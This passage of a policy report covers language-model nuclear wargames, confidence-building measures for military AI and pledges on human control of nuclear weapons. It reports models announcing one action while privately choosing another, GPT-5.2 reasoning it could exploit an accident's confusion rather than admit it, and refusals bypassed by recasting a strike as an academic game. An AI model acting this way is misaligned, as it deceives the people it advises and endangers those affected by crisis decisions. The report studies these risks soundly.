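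Each turn had three steps. A model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each action but not the value Payne gave it for scoring, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

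Payne also added accidents. Whenever a state took a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with a more severe one. Only the state that had the accident knew it was accidental.

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and states threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The first figure may be too high because it includes every action scored 450 or more for severity, and two of those actions, scored 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

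All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. In one of these cases, it had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time.

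Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. After actions rated 450 or more, the figure was 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in his appendix. But this is a demanding test of deterrence, because an opponent that stayed at the same level counted as a failure even if the threat had stopped it from going further.

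GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent when there was. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting can become dangerous in another. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one in which defeat meant the end of the regime, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

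The accidents in the games are relevant to proposals for an incident channel, an agreed line through which a government could tell a rival about an AI malfunction. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and a model could have admitted it in a public statement. Sometimes a model tried to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that it could use this to its advantage. A government in the same position might also see a benefit in staying silent.

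### Did the models escalate, or did the game make them?

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side with the higher-value action, in proportion to the gap between the two values. Suppose Norland launches an all-out conventional attack, worth 100, and Sudland makes a symbolic concession, worth −5. The gap is 105, and Norland gains territory. If Sudland instead uses a tactical nuclear weapon, worth 450, the gap is 350, and Sudland gains territory. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but a state won by taking enough territory or by holding more of it at the end, regardless of civilian deaths.

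Some of the prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. According to one, failure to strike first "means certain destruction", and according to another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. The models clearly used such information. For example, when GPT-5.2 was losing a game near the deadline, it called territory "the only victory metric" and chose a nuclear campaign.

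A related criticism is that the Cold War setting may have led the models to act out what they had learned about that period. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently despite receiving the same background. In the alliance scenario, for instance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

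This is a good argument that the models differ, but it does not explain their shared behavior, such as their refusal to make concessions, because they all played under the same rules. Payne also ran no comparison games with human players, who might have escalated under those rules too.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) identifies the models' training texts as a likely cause of their escalation. Much of the writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and much less is about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on the other side believing them. They usually keep their doubts private, so a model learns mainly from the threats.

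The explanation is plausible, but it does not easily account for the differences between models that probably learned from many of the same texts. Payne suggests that training in which people rate a model's answers may explain GPT-5.2's restraint, which later gave way under pressure. Panda and Reddie also write, incorrectly, that he blames escalation on this training.

Another possibility is that models escalate because a game gives them something to win. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only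 when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results cannot settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying separately whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. This would take few resources and resolve an important part of the dispute.

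Even if League and Dawson are right, a model that is peaceful until someone asks it to win could still offer dangerous advice, because armed forces normally give their planners an objective and would probably give one to an AI system as well.

### Newer models and different wording

Later tests suggest that prompt wording still strongly affects escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, into a dispute between allies over Greenland. Military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and leaving the alliance all counted as escalation. All eight models escalated more often when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation.

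The study also found that models from Chinese and Western developers escalated differently. If the United States and China each relied on their own models in a crisis, they might receive different advice about the same events. But the game did not simulate a nuclear crisis, and its results don't show how either government would use the models.

The effect of the coercion prompt was far too large to be chance, but this does not show that it would appear outside the game. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to repeatedly weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because more runs make the estimate more precise without removing any bias.

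Repeated runs are still necessary, because the same prompt can produce different decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rerunning a crisis simulation changed the models' choices. Its own tests repeat each scenario, shuffle the order of the possible answers and add framing sentences to otherwise identical questions. Payne's pairs of models usually played each scenario only once, so another run might have changed some of his results.

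Wording can also determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game over a fictional resource. Each model made a single decision after nine rounds of rising tension. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

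A model's refusal in an ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse inside military software, where the question might look like a technical exercise. A model that launches a strike in a game might also refuse if the prompt presented the crisis as real. In this game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game without any risk of retaliation.

These studies support a testing requirement more than any particular limit on weapons. Before using a model for crisis advice, an armed force could check whether the model's recommendations change with the wording, the deadline or the stated goal. It should at least tell its officers if they do.

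### From simulated leaders to military advisers

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and none of the models in his games resembles a system that armed forces are known to use. Maven, for example, gives information and recommendations to people who can reject them. Payne expects AI to become more involved in choosing targets, judging the risk of escalation and communicating during crises. Fujimoto and Benz also note that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, which makes it likely that similar models will become part of military tools.

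A more realistic experiment would give human officers a model as an adviser and vary its recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn's survey asked human decision-makers for their judgments outside a crisis, and Payne's games simulated a crisis without human players. Neither study can show whether an experienced officer would notice that a model was too aggressive, or would accept its advice because time was short.

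Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by language models show how the models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. They see more value in using AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's options and analyse notes afterwards. League and Dawson accept the point about human behaviour but think the models are worth studying too, because people and AI may make future decisions together.

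Both pairs of researchers have difficulty checking their results because nuclear powers have never fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Past crises offer some comparison, but a language model's training data may include how they ended. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened. A model that handled the Cuban missile crisis well might likewise only be repeating what Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

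## Which confidence-building measures have been proposed, and how would they work?

Most proposed confidence-building measures for military AI adapt rules that rivals already use for ships, aircraft and exercises. Governments wrote those rules for human crews, who can interpret an order and explain their actions afterwards, so negotiators would have to change the rules to suit machines.

### What the older agreements did

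By the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft were harassing each other so often that the United States proposed talks. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they stuck to practical questions and avoided political attention. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

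The agreement restricts dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, and it gives ships signals for announcing what they are doing, such as towing survey equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each side must also give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, pass on information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet the other side once a year to review the agreement. In a 1973 protocol, both countries promised not to make simulated attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

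The annual review let each navy complain about specific behaviour. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes US Navy Secretary John Lehman as saying in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the review, "those practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

This is good evidence that the agreement ended particular practices, but weaker evidence that it reduced the total number of incidents, because Lehman was praising his own navy's work and relations were already improving when the two countries signed. In April 1980 the United States still accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days.

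The agreement also covers only the high seas. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union considered its own. A similar agreement for uncrewed craft would need to cover disputed waters explicitly.

On land, the main precedent is the Vienna Document of 1990, which grew out of voluntary measures that 35 states agreed to in Helsinki in 1975. Its members, including Russia and the United States, exchange military information every year and accept inspections. Under the 2011 version, a state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers if there are at least 13,000. The document also sets thresholds for tanks and artillery but not for drones, so a state could hold an exercise with 2,000 drones and 200 operators without giving notice.

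The United States and China set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998. In 2014 they agreed on voluntary rules for encounters at sea, and they added rules for aircraft the following year. Under these rules, for example, crews should avoid aiming guns or fire-control radar at each other. The rules may have prevented some incidents, but CNAS notes that incidents have continued.

### Sharing information

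Under the least demanding proposals, governments would explain what their systems do and how they intend to use them. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS report, start with published principles for the responsible use of AI, though they present all their proposals as ideas to examine, not as recommendations. Publishing principles reveals no secrets, shows rivals that senior officials take accidents seriously, and gives officials who want more testing something to cite. But the principles become worthless or even harmful if the government visibly ignores them.

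*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Participants proposed system cards, which describe what a system is for, where it performs poorly and what testers found when they tried to make it fail. A card for a military system would also describe the danger of operators trusting the system too much.

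Such a card would help a rival interpret strange behaviour without giving away the system's design. If Norland had warned that its patrol drones sometimes mistook fishing buoys for mines, Sudland would be less alarmed to see one circling a buoy. But Sudland could also scatter buoys to confuse the drones, so Norland would probably disclose only weaknesses that were hard to exploit.

Rivals would also struggle to check a card. Shoker and colleagues point out that developers often test a base model and then release a modified version, which makes the results hard to reproduce. A government might exaggerate a system's abilities to deter an enemy or understate them to hide an advantage. The workshop proposed combining cards with joint red teaming, in which outsiders look for faults in the system. Companies already let outsiders test commercial models this way, but few armed forces would let a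 rival test a weapon.

Workshop participants also proposed a shared database of security incidents involving foundation models. An accident with older technology illustrates the benefit. In 2017, confusion over touchscreen controls contributed to the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. Other navies with similar controls could learn from that accident without having one themselves.

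Each navy would prefer to read the others' incident reports without filing any. The participants did not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would report one or how to make sure reports were accurate. Other industries use anonymous reports and trusted intermediaries, which would work better for software faults than for a collision that both sides had filmed.

Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, suggests that the United States and China first agree on categories of failures and incidents. He also wants them to define dangerous actions, including the difference between intentional and accidental disruption of a system. Shared definitions would show each government how the other was likely to judge an incident, without revealing anything about either side's weapons. They would also make a database possible later.

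Armed forces can also talk privately. CNAS suggests that one side could explain how an autonomous vehicle will behave before sending it into a contested area, and the other could ask questions. Both would reveal some of their doctrine, but they could clear up misunderstandings without having to look tough in public. Such talks would be most useful when mistrust is high, though they are also hardest to arrange then.

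### Giving notice

Kahl proposes that the two countries notify each other of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and discuss the safety lessons afterwards. The notice would reveal roughly when, where and on what scale an exercise would happen, but it would make the rival less likely to mistake the exercise for preparations to attack.

It is hard to decide which exercises states should announce. Observers usually cannot tell whether a drone uses AI, so a workable threshold would have to be based on something visible, such as the number of uncrewed craft operating at once. This would include some harmless exercises with remotely piloted drones, but announcing those would be a small burden.

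Giving notice of real deployments is more sensitive. CNAS suggests sharing information before autonomous systems enter disputed areas, and Sun Chenghao, from the Chinese side of the dialogue, also favours advance notice of deployments and reports after operations. A government that gave notice could avoid alarming its rival, but it would lose surprise and might help the rival capture the systems. Capture is a realistic worry, because China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016.

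Under another CNAS proposal, uncrewed craft that meet other forces would use lights, paint, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomously they were operating at that moment. The owner would reveal this information, and in return the other side could treat the craft with suitable caution.

But the marking would be reliable only if states applied it honestly. A government might mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous to make others keep away. Even an honest marking could mislead, because many craft switch between modes. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. A simpler marking that meant only "nobody aboard" would be less informative but much harder to misread.

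Kahl also wants standard procedures for communicating after an AI-enabled system has had unintended effects. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model. Under its procedure for interference with command and control networks, as summarised in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), a country that detects harmful interference may notify the other. If the second country finds that its own activities are responsible, it must act quickly to stop them.

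Suppose one of Norland's AI agents, meant to collect intelligence, starts to overload an air-traffic network in Sudland that the country's air force also uses. Sudland would report the disruption to Norland, which would check its operations and shut down the agent. Sudland would have to reveal that it had noticed the problem, and Norland would implicitly admit that it had been inside the network. Norland might prefer this awkward admission to having Sudland conclude that an air attack was about to begin.

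### Limiting behaviour

The most ambitious measure on the CNAS list, apart from its nuclear proposals, is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet, mainly at sea and in the air. It could also include notice of deployments and a way to consult after an incident, possibly through a hotline.

Such rules would be easier to verify than limits on software, because anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance. A state would have to reveal how its craft would act in an encounter, but a patient rival could learn much of this by watching. In return, its encounters would be more predictable, and it would have evidence if the rival broke the rules.

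Horowitz and Scharre compare such an agreement with prize law, which European states developed to govern warships and privateers that were out of contact with home for long periods. Prize law specified which ships they could attack, how ships identified themselves and how captors had to treat crews. The best rules of this kind are self-enforcing. For example, an army that kills people who surrender soon faces enemies who fight to the death.

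A "shoot-second" rule might work the same way. A government could announce that its autonomous boats would fire only if fired upon. If its rival did the same, neither side's boats would fire first, even without a signed agreement. But the rule relies on the boats recognising an attack correctly. A boat that mistook a signal flare for gunfire would fire first, even though it was following its instructions.

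Kahl would deal with that danger by requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one side's ships shadow the other's. This pledge would reveal no technical information and would not restrict wartime plans. But it would be hard to verify, and a rival could exploit it by jamming a boat's radio link so that it can't get permission to fire, then towing it away.

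Governments might accept the risk of losing an uncrewed boat, since that is better than having it start a war. Players in Lin-Greenberg's war games responded mildly to losing a drone. Governments would be less willing to accept the risk if the boat carried secret equipment or guarded something valuable.

Prize law also shows how such rules can collapse. In the First World War, a submarine had to surface to follow the rules, which exposed it to attack. Germany eventually abandoned them and adopted unrestricted submarine warfare. States would have the same reason to abandon drone rules if obeying them made a craft an easy target.

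The simplest limit is to keep autonomous craft out of certain places. CNAS suggests excluding them from demilitarised zones, airline routes and areas where territorial claims overlap. Observers could not tell which uncrewed craft were autonomous, so a closed area would be relatively easy to monitor if it excluded all of them. Each side would give up some surveillance in return for fewer dangerous encounters. But a government may fear that staying out will weaken its claim to the area. CNAS therefore expects closed areas to work best where both sides already acknowledge a dispute and have some arrangements to keep their forces apart.

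### Two uncrewed vessels meet

Suppose Norland and Sudland now patrol their disputed strait with armed uncrewed vessels. One night two of these vessels approach each other head-on at 20 knots each. Without an agreement, the encounter might go like this:

1. Sudland's vessel holds its course, because its designers did not want it to give way in waters that Sudland claims.
2. Norland's vessel treats anything within 500 metres as a possible attacker and aims its gun. At a combined speed of 40 knots, the two vessels will meet in about 24 seconds.
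3. A Norland operator who is watching several vessels receives an alert but is still trying to understand it when the gun fires.
4. Sudland's headquarters loses contact with its vessel. Nobody there knows whether Norland ordered the shot, so Sudland sends a crewed warship to recover the wreck.
5. Norland's leaders, who did not order the shot, see a warship heading for their patrol and send one too.

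Nobody has died at this point, but two crewed warships are now approaching each other and both governments think the other started it.

Now suppose the countries have an autonomous incidents agreement that combines several of the measures above:

1. A week earlier, both governments announced that they would have uncrewed vessels in the strait. Each vessel shows a light that means nobody is aboard.
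2. Vessels that meet head-on must turn to starboard when they are 2,000 metres apart, and they may not aim weapons. At the same combined speed, this gives the operators about 97 seconds.
3. Sudland's vessel doesn't turn because its rudder has jammed. Norland's vessel turns away as the rules require and alerts its operator, who must authorise any shot.
4. The operator sees a vessel moving in a straight line with no weapon aimed, and does not authorise one. Norland's duty officer calls Sudland's, who stops the vessel's engine remotely.
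5. At the next annual review, the two navies discuss whether a vessel with a steering fault should have to stop automatically.

The greater distance gives the operator time to think, and the human authorisation rule prevents the software from acting before the operator decides. The ban on aiming weapons makes the fault look less like an attack. Sudland can use its own radar and cameras to check that Norland's vessel turned away, but it has to take Norland's word that the gun would not have fired automatically.

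The agreement would also help if Norland's gun malfunctioned and fired anyway. Norland could report the fault, withdraw vessels of the same type and hand over the relevant logs. Sudland might still suspect a deliberate attack, particularly if it happened twice. But Norland's explanation would sound less improvised because it would have followed a procedure both sides had agreed on in advance.

Neither country would sign if turning away could count as giving up its claim, so the agreement would have to state that conduct under it has no effect on sovereignty. It would also have to state that it covers uncrewed vessels. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, so a government could argue that rules for warships do not apply to an uncrewed vessel.

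The rules would be less effective against deliberate provocation. For example, Norland could have a vessel follow Sudland's patrols all day at 2,001 metres without breaking any of them. Sudland could still complain about this at the annual review.

### What governments might accept

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to find out which measures states would support. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) set out a two-stage plan in which UNIDIR would first map the risks of military AI and then explore with governments and experts which measures could reduce them.

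The second stage produced ten suggested measures, some with more than one version. In May 2024, representatives of states from every UN regional group scored them from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the average scores that Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a later report with the same title, gives:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
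|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

States were most comfortable with writing their own strategies, which requires nothing from a rival. They expected principles for high-risk uses to achieve more but found them harder to accept. They found military talks both acceptable and promising, probably because talks address dangerous situations without committing anyone to a result. They responded less favorably to the code of conduct, which is the closest of these measures to an autonomous incidents agreement. Puscas suggests that some states may see promoting a code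 as a distraction from their campaign for a binding treaty.

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little in a small survey, and Puscas warns that the scores do not represent all UN members. The scores also do not show how individual countries voted. An average score matters less for preventing a war between major powers than whether the United States, China and Russia would take part.

UNIDIR's report also cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. Its members are supposed to submit regular declarations about their biological research and facilities, but many do so inconsistently or not at all. Some mistakes come from haste or poor coordination between agencies, but a rival may see them as attempts to hide something. For AI, requiring a short report after a serious incident would probably build more confidence than requiring a long annual form that few governments completed properly.

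*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) distinguishes measures based on capabilities, such as data exchanges and verification, from those based on behaviour, such as crisis hotlines and structured talks. Romansky argues that behaviour-based measures can work without verification, which is useful when the capability is mostly software.

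Romansky also sees a model in the European Union's AI Act, which divides civilian uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans those in the highest level and relies on voluntary codes for those in the lowest. Military negotiators could likewise list specific risks and decide which rules each one needs, instead of debating general principles. She also wants them to involve companies and technical experts in a structured way, and to create an international body to provide expertise.

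Ranking risks is the most useful of these ideas, but the levels would have to differ from those in the AI Act, which mainly addresses harm to people's safety and rights. A ranking based on risks to stability would put software that tracks missile launchers near the top, even if it never harmed a civilian.

The Act is less helpful as a guide to enforcement. It exempts systems developed exclusively for military purposes, and it is binding law that lets authorities demand documents from developers. No authority could demand such documents from the American and Chinese armed forces. Romansky herself thinks an international body for military AI probably couldn't punish anyone, and expects it to begin by providing expertise.

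### Would rivals keep to them in a crisis?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is good evidence that confidence-building measures can work between states that do not already want calm, which sceptics doubt. The Soviet Union violated the agreement in April 1980, a few months after invading Afghanistan, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. Winkler recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser objected because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May, declined the more extravagant social events and raised the incidents. The reviews continued in each of the next three years.

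The Vienna Document did much worse in February 2022, when Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, which was at least a warning, and it invaded less than two weeks later. Unlike the two navies in 1980, which were rivals but did not want a battle at sea, Russia had decided to fight, and no request for information could have changed that.

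A measure that fails to prevent violence can still limit it. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border when their troops fought there in 2020. CNAS notes that both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and thinks this probably reduced deaths.

Confidence-building measures can work between rivals who do not trust each other, as long as they all want to avoid a particular kind of accident. CNAS doubts that the United States, China and Russia have clearly shared interests in cyberspace, where each gains from operating inside the others' networks. Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft therefore look more promising than rules for AI agents in cyber operations.

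### Deception and risky patrols

States can also use these measures to mislead. In 2017 Russia and Belarus said 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad exercise, just below the Vienna Document's threshold for inviting observers. NATO concluded the real number was significantly higher. Puscas lists deception as a common problem with confidence-building measures, along with states implementing them selectively or changing course when domestic politics shift.

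CNAS adds that cheating could hurt democracies more, because their bureaucracies often make them more likely to keep agreements. This matters most when a state gives up a capability because it believes its rival has done the same, so Horowitz and Scharre lean towards less formal codes of conduct that do not lead states to cut back their capabilities.

The risk of deception is a good reason to choose measures carefully, but not to reject all of them. A false claim about testing could go unnoticed for years, whereas radar can detect a vessel that breaks a distance rule. Governments could therefore rely on observable rules from the beginning and treat system cards and markings as useful hints. If a rival lied about an exercise, they would lose little as long as they kept watching with their own satellites.

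China's armed forces have raised a different concern. Shoker and colleagues report that when the Chinese military refused an American call during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023, some researchers explained that it sees confidence-building measures as "disadvantageous" and as normalising "increasingly brazen behavior". If rules make close surveillance safer, the country that does more of it has less reason to stop. This would favour the United States, which patrols near China far more than China patrols near the United States.

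The events of 1980 lend this some support. The American ship at the centre of the dispute, the USS Harlan County, had gone to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, where the Soviet Union protected its missile submarines. The rules made such missions safer but no less threatening. Uncrewed craft could make the problem worse. Lin-Greenberg expects leaders to start more confrontations when no crew is at risk.

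The usual reply is that the patrols will happen with or without rules. American ships were watching the Soviet fleet long before 1972 and would have continued without rules. This reply is less convincing for uncrewed patrols, because they are still growing and better rules might encourage them.

A fairer agreement would combine rules for encounters with limits on where they take place. For example, the United States could keep its autonomous craft a certain distance from the waters where China's missile submarines operate, in return for China agreeing not to harass or seize American craft elsewhere. This would move patrols that China objects to farther away, rather than only make them safer. The United States would lose some intelligence about the submarines, and China might have to reveal roughly where they operate.

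## What limits would keep AI out of nuclear decisions?

Confidence-building measures leave armed forces largely free to use AI as they like, but some governments have declared limits on its role in nuclear weapons decisions. The United States, China, Britain and France have all stated that humans will keep control over the use of these weapons. But their statements cover different parts of nuclear command and control, and none defines "control".

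### From warning to launch

Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes the American definition of nuclear command and control, which centres on the president's authority over nuclear operations. When sensors report an attack, the work has roughly five steps, and AI could enter each of them:

| Step | What people do now | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
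| Warning | Watch satellite and radar data for missile launches | Software separates launches from clouds, sunlight and decoys |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real and where it is heading | A model combines sensor data with intelligence and estimates the probability of an attack |
| Communication | Connect leaders, advisers and forces | Software routes messages around damaged or jammed links |
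| Decision | Choose whether and how to respond | A decision-support system ranks the options and predicts the enemy's reaction |
| Execution | Authenticate the order and launch | Software assigns new targets or guides the weapon |

AI could also influence a launch long before a crisis, when officers prepare the options a leader would choose from. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes planning and predictive maintenance as areas where AI could make nuclear forces safer and more efficient. Maintenance software has little effect on whether a leader launches, but planning software could have a large effect by determining which options the leader sees.

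A complete ban on AI in nuclear systems would have drawbacks. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argue in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and by helping a country's forces survive an attack and retaliate. Most proposals therefore try to exclude only particular uses.

The most common limit requires a human to make the launch decision but does not cover the analysis that informs it. Suppose that only Norland's president may order a nuclear launch. A model estimates that an attack is 97 per cent likely, and another cuts forty response plans to three, all of them nuclear. With six minutes left, she picks one. Norland has kept its promise that a human decides, even though software made most of the judgements that led to her choice.

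In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people caught the errors while assessing the warnings. A pledge that covers only the leader's decision would allow a government to replace everyone who does that checking with AI.

Governments would have a reason to replace the officers who check warnings, because checking takes time. According to the Arms Control Association article, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios, but only minutes if they plan to launch on warning. For example, if a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, and detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 5, reaching the leader 4 and carrying out the order 6, the leader has 8 minutes to decide. Software that cut assessment to 1 minute would give the leader 12 minutes, but without the officer, a false alarm might go unnoticed.

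### What nuclear states are adding

Nuclear states disclose little about their use of AI in nuclear systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The United States told the United Nations in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that it was integrating AI into its armed forces and expected the technology to improve international stability.

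None of this is evidence that any country lets AI order a launch. It is also compatible with the AI Frontiers essay's view that armed forces are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions, because "nuclear-related" can include much that happens before a decision. When a government adds AI for conventional war to a satellite or network that nuclear forces also use, that AI can end up supplying information to nuclear commanders.

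AI may also enter nuclear forces through suppliers. In the SIPRI paper *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) consider it likely that some contractors or subcontractors in the nuclear weapons industry will adopt AI. A government could promise in good faith to keep AI out of part of its nuclear forces without knowing about all the AI its suppliers had used.

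### What governments have promised

Britain, France and the United States made the first of the current pledges in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also described procedures to give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis.

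The United States included the same wording about human control in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before launching the declaration that November. Su and colleagues report that American consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion".

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment covers only that decision, not the use of AI in warning systems or in advice to leaders, and it includes no definitions, reports or inspections. It did put China's position on record, which American officials had been seeking. Scharre and Depp revisited their argument in War on the Rocks in June 2026 and called the agreement a valuable first step, but said much work remained.

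The 2022 wording covers more, since "informing" a decision should include warning and assessment, and "executing" it should include the launch. But a government could decide that a piece of analysis was not "critical", or that an officer watching a screen was "involved". China has not adopted this wider wording. Two months before the Lima meeting, it attended a summit on military AI in South Korea but did not endorse the final document, which repeated the 2022 pledge. It may have had other objections to the document.

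The main gap is Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Su and colleagues describe American efforts to obtain similar commitments from Russia and China, and record progress only with China. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 lists American, Chinese, British and French pledges but none from Russia.

### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico proposed that resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. The demand covers the whole chain from warning to execution, but "oversight" might require only that a person watches a machine and can stop it.

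The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. It asks governments to explain how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and as far as national security allows. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the text on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

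None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the draft resolution in the First Committee. The United Nations voting record shows that six voted against it and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the text or parts of it.

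France explained in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that it, Britain and the United States voted as they did because the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three countries also repeated their 2022 pledge, which shows that the Trump administration still stood by it in October 2025 and that the three governments were not defending a right to let machines launch nuclear weapons.

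Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the American vote as part of a wider resistance to international control of AI. The United States did object to such control when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, but the joint statement on the nuclear text made a narrower argument.

Some countries outside the nuclear group had similar doubts. In a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan says it abstained because the text needed to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the resolution might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. It also wanted more detail on what human control requires in the nuclear field. Egypt, by contrast, complained that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition on disarmament and that nuclear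 powers had still rejected it.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, blames the resolution's limits on rivalry, uneven commitments and the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The votes support this explanation. Most countries want what the resolution calls for, but the countries that own the systems it covers have not accepted it as a rule.

### Red lines around nuclear command

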